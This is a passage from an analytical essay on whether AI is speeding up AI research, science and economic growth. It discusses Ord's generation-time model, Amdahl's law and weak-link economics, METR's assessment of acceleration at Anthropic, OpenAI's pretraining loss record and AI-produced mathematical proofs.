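Ord's model, from August 2026, adds the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, and the new model can't help with research until it's trained. Formulas like the one behind the first table leave out this delay because they treat progress as continuous. With λ = 0.6, they imply that software would double every six weeks after a millionfold improvement, and eventually every second.

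If there is a minimum generation time, progress can't become infinite by a particular date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last, but it can still accelerate. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply AI's efficiency by 2, then 4, then 16. The growth rate rises each time, even though the generations don't get any shorter.

Some rounds of improvement are already very short. For example, AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects a model to its tools. Ord thinks such changes would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. The slower parts of the process would then determine how fast AI could keep improving.

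Ord therefore finds a temporary acceleration plausible. As AI took over from human researchers, each generation of AI would take less time to develop, and growth would speed up. Once that time could get no shorter, growth might settle at a constant percentage rate, and later slow down as AI approached some limit. For example, if each generation doubled the efficiency of AI, and automation cut the generation time from a year to a month, efficiency would go from doubling once a year to doubling twelve times a year. It would then grow exponentially again, by a factor of about 4,000 each year.

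## What could keep faster research from becoming faster technology?

Suppose an AI system designs a better battery in an afternoon. Engineers still have to build samples, then charge and drain them for months to see how they age. If the samples last, the manufacturer needs safety approval, a factory and a connection to the electricity grid. Carmakers have to redesign their cars around the new battery, and most drivers will keep their current car until it wears out. AI could shorten some of these steps, but they would still take time.

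The slow steps matter more when they take up a larger share of the total time. If thinking takes eight years of a ten-year project and AI makes it ten times as fast, those eight years shrink to 0.8. The other two years stay the same, so the project takes 2.8 years and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, a fivefold speed-up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

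| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

After the speed-up, the slow steps also take up a larger share of the project's time. In the first row, their share rises from 20 to 71 per cent, so speeding up the thinking further would achieve little.

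These figures describe a single project, and a long wait for each product doesn't necessarily mean fewer new products each year. If AI came up with ten times as many good battery designs and companies could test them all at the same time, ten times as many would reach the market each year, after the same wait. The slow steps limit the overall pace when there isn't enough capacity to test everything, or when people need to use one invention before they can develop the next.

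### A drug found with AI

Drug development has some of the slowest steps of any field. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein it blocks. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), early drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, while the company's own projects take 12 to 18 months on average. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after this stage its projects move at the same speed as other companies'.

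Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. In July 2026, it announced the start of its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, and planned to enrol the first patient by September. The table shows the rest of the plan, based on dates from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
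| Treat the last patient for a year | November 2029 | 12 |
| Analyse the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Prepare the application for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

Faster analysis and paperwork could save at most four of the 48 months in the table. The whole path from protein to approval would take almost eleven years. If AI saved one to three years at the start, it shortened the path by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

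Some of the remaining time depends on money and organisation. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months, and adding hospitals could speed up enrolment. The year of treatment is harder to cut, because doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts. In an earlier 12-week trial, patients on the most promising dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But that trial had only 71 patients, divided into four groups, and was designed mainly to test safety. Several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the last decade, according to *AI Meets IPF*, so approval is far from certain.

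AI might help medicine more by picking better drugs to test than by finding them sooner. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better predictions raise that to three in ten. Testing the same number of drugs would then yield three times as many successful ones, even if each trial took as long as before.

Other fields depend less on slow tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can use reasoning and simulation. It predicts smaller gains in particle physics and drug development.

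### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, and extra diagnoses can't replace them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. They found that essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold growth back, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

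Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". In its simplest form, their formula for output is:

output = (sum over all tasks of amount^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the economy needs some of every task. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/first amount + 1/second amount). If both amounts are 2, output is 1. If the first amount rises to infinity while the second stays at 2, output only doubles to 2.

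Now suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks used to account for a share s of total costs, output would be multiplied by:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the calculation is the same as the one for the project. If 80 per cent of the work can be done in unlimited amounts, output becomes five times as large.

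| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 80% of costs | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The second row is their rough estimate for all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, so on their assumptions even infinite productivity at this work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. As automated tasks become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the tasks that have barely improved come to make up most of the costs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

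The calculation assumes that everyone stays in the job they had before. In a simple economy where people did all the work, and those whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining two-thirds of tasks, output would rise by nearly 80 per cent instead of 19. The choice of σ makes an even bigger difference. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how well capital and labour replace each other, and Tadepalli uses 0.61 for tasks within AI research.

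Jones and Tonetti predict growth using a model in which machines take over more tasks each year, in both research and production. They run two main scenarios.

| | AI continues past trends in US business | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve at a task than people do | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
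| Incomes become infinite | not this century | shortly before 2060 |

(The version of the paper that Bayesian Investor criticised has growth of 13 per cent in 2040.) If a few essential tasks always needed people, growth in either scenario would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. But in the slower scenario, this limit would take about 75 years to make a visible difference. Until then, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks they can eventually do.

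The historical evidence for weak links is suggestive but fragile. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of their later TFP growth would have disappeared, even if machines had still improved as they did. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

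*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI company executives do. But both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about how fast automation will happen.

### Will AI spread like electricity?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and describes four stages, each with its own limit on speed: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt.

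Factories, for example, were slow to adapt to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after redesigning their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Turning a method into a product can be just as slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill someone. In addition, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

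Tests can miss serious faults too. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, because an AI system that improved its own design would still face the same regulations and need real-world experiments. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

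The comparison with electricity is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanently slow pace. AI may be able to help companies reorganise, whereas electric motors couldn't help factory owners work out a better layout. The companies that develop AI also face little delay in adopting it themselves, and are more likely to be held back by a shortage of computing power. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical but argues that Kapoor and Narayanan understate its overall impact.

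If AI has to learn each job from experience in real workplaces, both its abilities and its economic effects will grow slowly. Companies could adopt it with much less preparation if developers can build highly capable AI in what Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* calls an "ivory tower", where it learns most of what it needs from documents and simulations.

### Ways past the limits

A weak link holds growth back only until someone automates it or finds a way around it. If machines do half of all tasks cheaply and in abundance, people can concentrate on the other half. When the share of tasks that need people halves again, twice as many people can work on each remaining task, and fewer tasks are left to limit output. With σ at 0.3, each halving multiplies output by about 2.7. The effect on yearly growth depends on how long each halving takes.

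| Time for the share of tasks that need people to halve | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 40 years (US business, 1950–2023) | 2.5% |
| 17 years (initial pace in the computer-industry scenario) | 6% |
| 5 years | 22% |

The first two times follow from Jones and Tonetti's figures. The third is an illustration, but it shows why Davidson and colleagues can include bottlenecks in their model and still get explosive growth when automation is fast enough. The calculation counts a task as automated only once machines do it throughout the economy, so slow adoption would lengthen the halving time. If automation stopped, this source of growth would stop too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* concludes more cautiously that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

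Many of the hardest steps between research and technology are physical, and robots that build more robots could let people overcome them by spending money. If the number of these robots doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to lead to this kind of explosive industrial expansion. The early doublings would still depend on human builders, existing mines and power stations, and permission to build, so the expansion could be slow to start.

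AI can also reduce the number of physical experiments needed. Insilico makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project, and robots do some of its laboratory work. Simulation could reduce the number further where scientists know the rules of a system well. AlphaZero could practise in simulation because the rules of chess are fully known. But nobody can yet simulate a human lung well enough to replace a year-long trial, and building such a simulation would require a lot of patient data.

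Competition gives companies a reason to adopt AI sooner. If one manufacturer redesigns its factory around AI and cuts its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose customers, and a new company can start with the better design. Air traffic control has no competitors, so it faces less pressure to adopt AI. Competition can also waste the gains from AI. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, neither is better off.

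Governments can remove some delays whenever they choose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because a rule required at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The vaccine still reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, far sooner than vaccines usually do. This was partly because governments and companies ran steps in parallel and built production capacity before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

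The same limits offer much less protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Charles Jones adds that weak links make an economy easier to damage, because breaking one essential part can stop everything that depends on it. For example, someone could use AI to attack the financial system long before AI had much effect on economic growth.

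## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Any speedup in research from AI should appear first inside the companies that develop it, since they can adopt new models with little delay. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI. Yet AI systems still do poorly at carrying out AI research on their own.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

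The evidence on Anthropic comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

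The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

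| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3–3) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may understate how good its models were, which would probably make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

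The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared in spring 2026, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The strongest evidence for a lasting change in pace therefore covers only a few months and comes from models that outsiders can't test.

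### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace rose by only 30 per cent in total, the same share would mean that AI made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

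The 80 per cent is METR's judgement, based partly on ruling out another cause. METR is confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster, so although more computing power helped in both periods, it can't explain why progress was quicker in the second. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace. For late 2025, though, METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role.

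The surveys are hard to use as evidence. In the company's informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, if staff did 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, but the rest, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

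The amount of code written is easier to measure, but still hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies a gain of more than twofold in each researcher's output. For example, if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That could be badly wrong, because AI agents can easily write longer programs than a person would for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

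Faster AI progress alone is weak evidence that AI is doing the research, as an earlier speed-up shows. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth showed no acceleration. On the three that sped up, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Developers had changed how they trained models and how much computing the models used to answer, which could explain the faster trend even if people had done all the research.

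### What might slow it down

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic improvements, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence that any of them would be a serious obstacle. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more data, so it isn't confident in the result.

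The finding about experiments is the most interesting, because a shortage of computing power to run them might stop an acceleration that relied on better software alone. But Anthropic was still adding computing power during the study, so its experience can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing while the number of AI researchers kept rising.

People were still essential to the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. However, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

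Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

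METR was free to reach its own conclusions, and it said Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR staff disagreed about how to interpret the hidden evidence, though most of those on the project accepted a figure of about two.

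### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text before developers train it for particular uses. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

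The table lists some of the figures. The second column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. (The typical value here is a geometric average.)

| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
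| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Not yet reached |

The gains look small, but OpenAI associates them with large changes in what models can do. Loss also doesn't measure all progress. For example, letting a model reason in writing makes it much more capable without lowering its loss.

OpenAI's record shows loss falling much faster in 2026 than before. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws (formulas fitted to earlier training runs), each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. Progress should have slowed unless OpenAI increased its inputs very quickly or found much better methods.

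OpenAI attributes the sharp fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. So the fall doesn't show that AI made research much faster. If a large new cluster of chips or a method that took years to develop came into use in early 2026, loss could drop quickly and then go back to falling more slowly.

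Toby Ord worries that the sudden fall in loss could partly be a measurement artefact, meaning that the models improved less than the numbers suggest. One reason for concern is that OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. If AI wrote some of that code, newer models might predict it well because they learned from similar AI-written code. OpenAI could check this by testing the same models on unpublished text that people wrote before 2022. If loss on that text had fallen just as sharply, AI-written code could not be the explanation.

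Even if the fall is real, it is better evidence of what AI research could achieve next than of what AI has already contributed. OpenAI, which published the record partly to support a proposal for shared limits, thinks AI could conceivably produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. It bases this on mathematics, where its models suddenly began to solve problems that had occupied researchers for years. The comparison is reasonable, but pretraining ideas, unlike mathematical proofs, usually need a training run to confirm them, and some work on small models but fail on large ones.

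### AI working alone

METR compared AI with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already improved the training program many times, so further gains were hard to find. METR measured the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve equal gains. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

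METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two experienced contributors said that making training 1 per cent faster took about 16 hours, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running AI agents that started from a March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2 per cent, or about one second. People would have achieved about 4 per cent for $10,000, which is more than any of the agents did.

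The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their final programs. The newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest would have accepted only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes. These gains were still small compared with everything people had spent on the problem. The estimate of human costs is also rough, and AI companies may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the results a poor guide to new problems.

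Ramez Naam argues that real work inside companies lags behind what benchmarks suggest. In a software example from METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The tests checked whether the code worked, but maintainers also have to keep working with it afterwards.

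This criticism matters for the Anthropic study, because its central measurement also comes from benchmarks. But a lag wouldn't necessarily make the estimated acceleration too high. If useful work always trailed the benchmarks by six months, it would speed up by the same amount six months later. The estimate would be too high if the gap were growing, for instance because developers increasingly trained models on tasks that are easy to check. METR lists the index's focus on such tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

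### How all of this can be true

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing AI that helps researchers with AI that replaces them. Suppose every project at a company takes ten days of work. AI can do five of those days' work almost instantly, but people still have to choose the question, spot misleading results and decide what to try next. The company finishes projects twice as fast with AI's help, yet an AI system working alone fails every project. Anthropic's researchers work with AI in roughly this way, whereas METR's speedrun experiment tested AI working alone.

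Anthropic's staff were also using unreleased models, with far more computing power than outside testers can afford. METR's speedrun results come from older models, and the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 suggests that such results go out of date quickly. This makes the speedrun weaker evidence about what AI could do inside the leading companies by the end of 2026.

OpenAI's record raises the further possibility that progress at the leading companies has sped up for several reasons at once. AI assistance could have raised the pace moderately while new computing power and long-running research projects produced a larger jump. METR's work at Anthropic makes it unlikely that faster growth in the computing power used for training explains the speedup there, but it doesn't rule out a lucky run of human ideas.

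My best reading would therefore be too simple if it treated every faster trend as the work of AI.

### The measurement that would help most

The best evidence of how much AI contributes would come from a trial in which researchers worked on the same kinds of problems with and without AI, and with the same computing budget for experiments. METR says such a comparison would be very informative but hard to organise.

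In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to measure how AI affected software developers' productivity. By February 2026, it considered the results unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR 2026). Those who expected to gain most from AI probably had the strongest reason to refuse, and their absence would make its benefits look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join.

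A company could avoid much of this problem by giving every team AI but varying the model. Half of the teams, chosen at random, might use the newest internal model while the others used one from a year earlier. Each team would try to reduce the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard, and other researchers would check the results on a larger model. If the teams with the newer model made progress almost twice as fast, AI could explain most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. If they were only 10 per cent faster, that acceleration probably came mainly from other causes, or from benchmarks that exaggerate it.

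Repeating the experiment with each new model would also show whether the gains grow from one generation to the next, which would help indicate whether the acceleration could sustain itself. A company running the experiment would lose some progress, since half of its teams would have to use an outdated model for several weeks.

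## Is AI already speeding up other science and the economy?

AI has clearly sped up mathematics. Elsewhere, the gains so far are smaller or harder to see. Scientists save time but have more ideas waiting to be tested, programmers write far more code but release only somewhat more software, and national statistics show at most a small effect on productivity.

### Six months in mathematics

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields for AI to speed up, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. Most recent checks use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. The table lists some of the main results of 2026 by release date.

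| Released | Result | Open since | Company whose AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | 1930s | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, among hundreds of other results | 2002 | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
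| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Anthropic |
| 23 November | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | Anthropic, OpenAI |

OpenAI (2026) announced the May result, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing in total. A month later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.

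On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a standard prompt that asked for a full solution even if the problem was open. The model produced 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, the whole collection took as much computing as one chatbot working non-stop for three months, though failed attempts may have added to the total.

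The Unique Games Conjecture, one of the October results, is about how close fast methods can get to the best answer. Suppose you want to split the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is impractical for large networks, but a fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 88 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve.

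The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list. A condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Clever methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that each extra variable would still, on average, multiply the work by some fixed factor above 1. The new algorithms refute this, because the factor falls towards 1 as the puzzle grows. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, explains that OpenAI's algorithm even counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding one.

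Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably fast method of adding and multiplying exists for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic showed that for a grid with *n* rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as e^(k·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant *k*. That eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n* but is far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method. P versus NP remains open.

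The Riemann hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified it the next day in a joint statement.

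### How much people contributed

The amount of human help varied widely. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI dates its own model's refutation to the same day. For most of OpenAI's earlier October results, people supplied little more than the problem and the prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions exceptions, including a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, for which people also edited the write-up.

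Alpöge played a larger role in the Riemann proof. He thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that after that, "Claude far outpaced me".

Researchers outside the AI companies are getting similar help from a publicly available model. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song whose method settles a decades-old question about finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The three researchers credit GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas and say they mostly checked and simplified the argument.

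The speed of these advances surprised forecasters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI or people would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but one came exactly six months after the unit distance result.

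Mathematics may not keep moving at the pace of this burst of results. A new model can work through problems that people have collected for decades, and may solve all those within its reach in a few weeks. Further progress then depends on a better model or new problems. Companies also choose when to publish, so release dates can make progress look more sudden than it was. But the models have solved more than easy problems that people had overlooked, since the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

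### Proofs that few people understand

As AI took over more of the solving, understanding the solutions became the slow part. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his own proof. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told The Standard in an interview (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he expects AI to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least until AI improves further.

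Formal checking is of limited help with this, because the written paper may give a different argument from the one the computer checked. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

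OpenAI has tried to get its results explained faster. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it asked a group of experts, including the people who proposed the hypothesis, to write their own account of the 3-SAT result. Some of the results may also be easier to follow than they look. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's step towards the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had already toyed with.

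Slow human understanding doesn't have to slow AI down, because an AI system can use a verified theorem in its next proof whether or not anyone understands it. But people do need to understand a result to know which other problems its methods might solve, or to turn it into something useful.

Most of these results have little practical use so far. The 3-SAT algorithms are purely theoretical, and Anthropic's paper makes no claim about solving such puzzles in practice. The best earlier method for connecting a network was already so close to ideal that the improvement would make little practical difference. Better algorithms may follow, but for now AI has sped up mathematics much more than the technology that depends on it.

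### More ideas than scientists can test

Researchers in most sciences have to test ideas against the world, and the slow steps in drug trials are an extreme example. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

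If saving seven hours lets a scientist do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, they could do about 21 per cent more each week, but only if every other part of the research, such as access to equipment, also grew by 21 per cent.

The survey suggests that AI often doesn't speed up the whole research process. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff think of twelve, so the backlog grows by two a month. If AI helps them think of twenty, the laboratory still tests only ten, and the backlog grows by ten a month. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

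A longer list can still be useful. If scientists pick the most promising ideas from it, the same ten tests a month will produce more discoveries. The survey doesn't measure whether this happens. People also often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and Google and Google DeepMind, which took part in the study, sell AI. The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable, since a company that wanted to make AI look good would have little reason to prefer them.

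### Twice the code, but not twice the software

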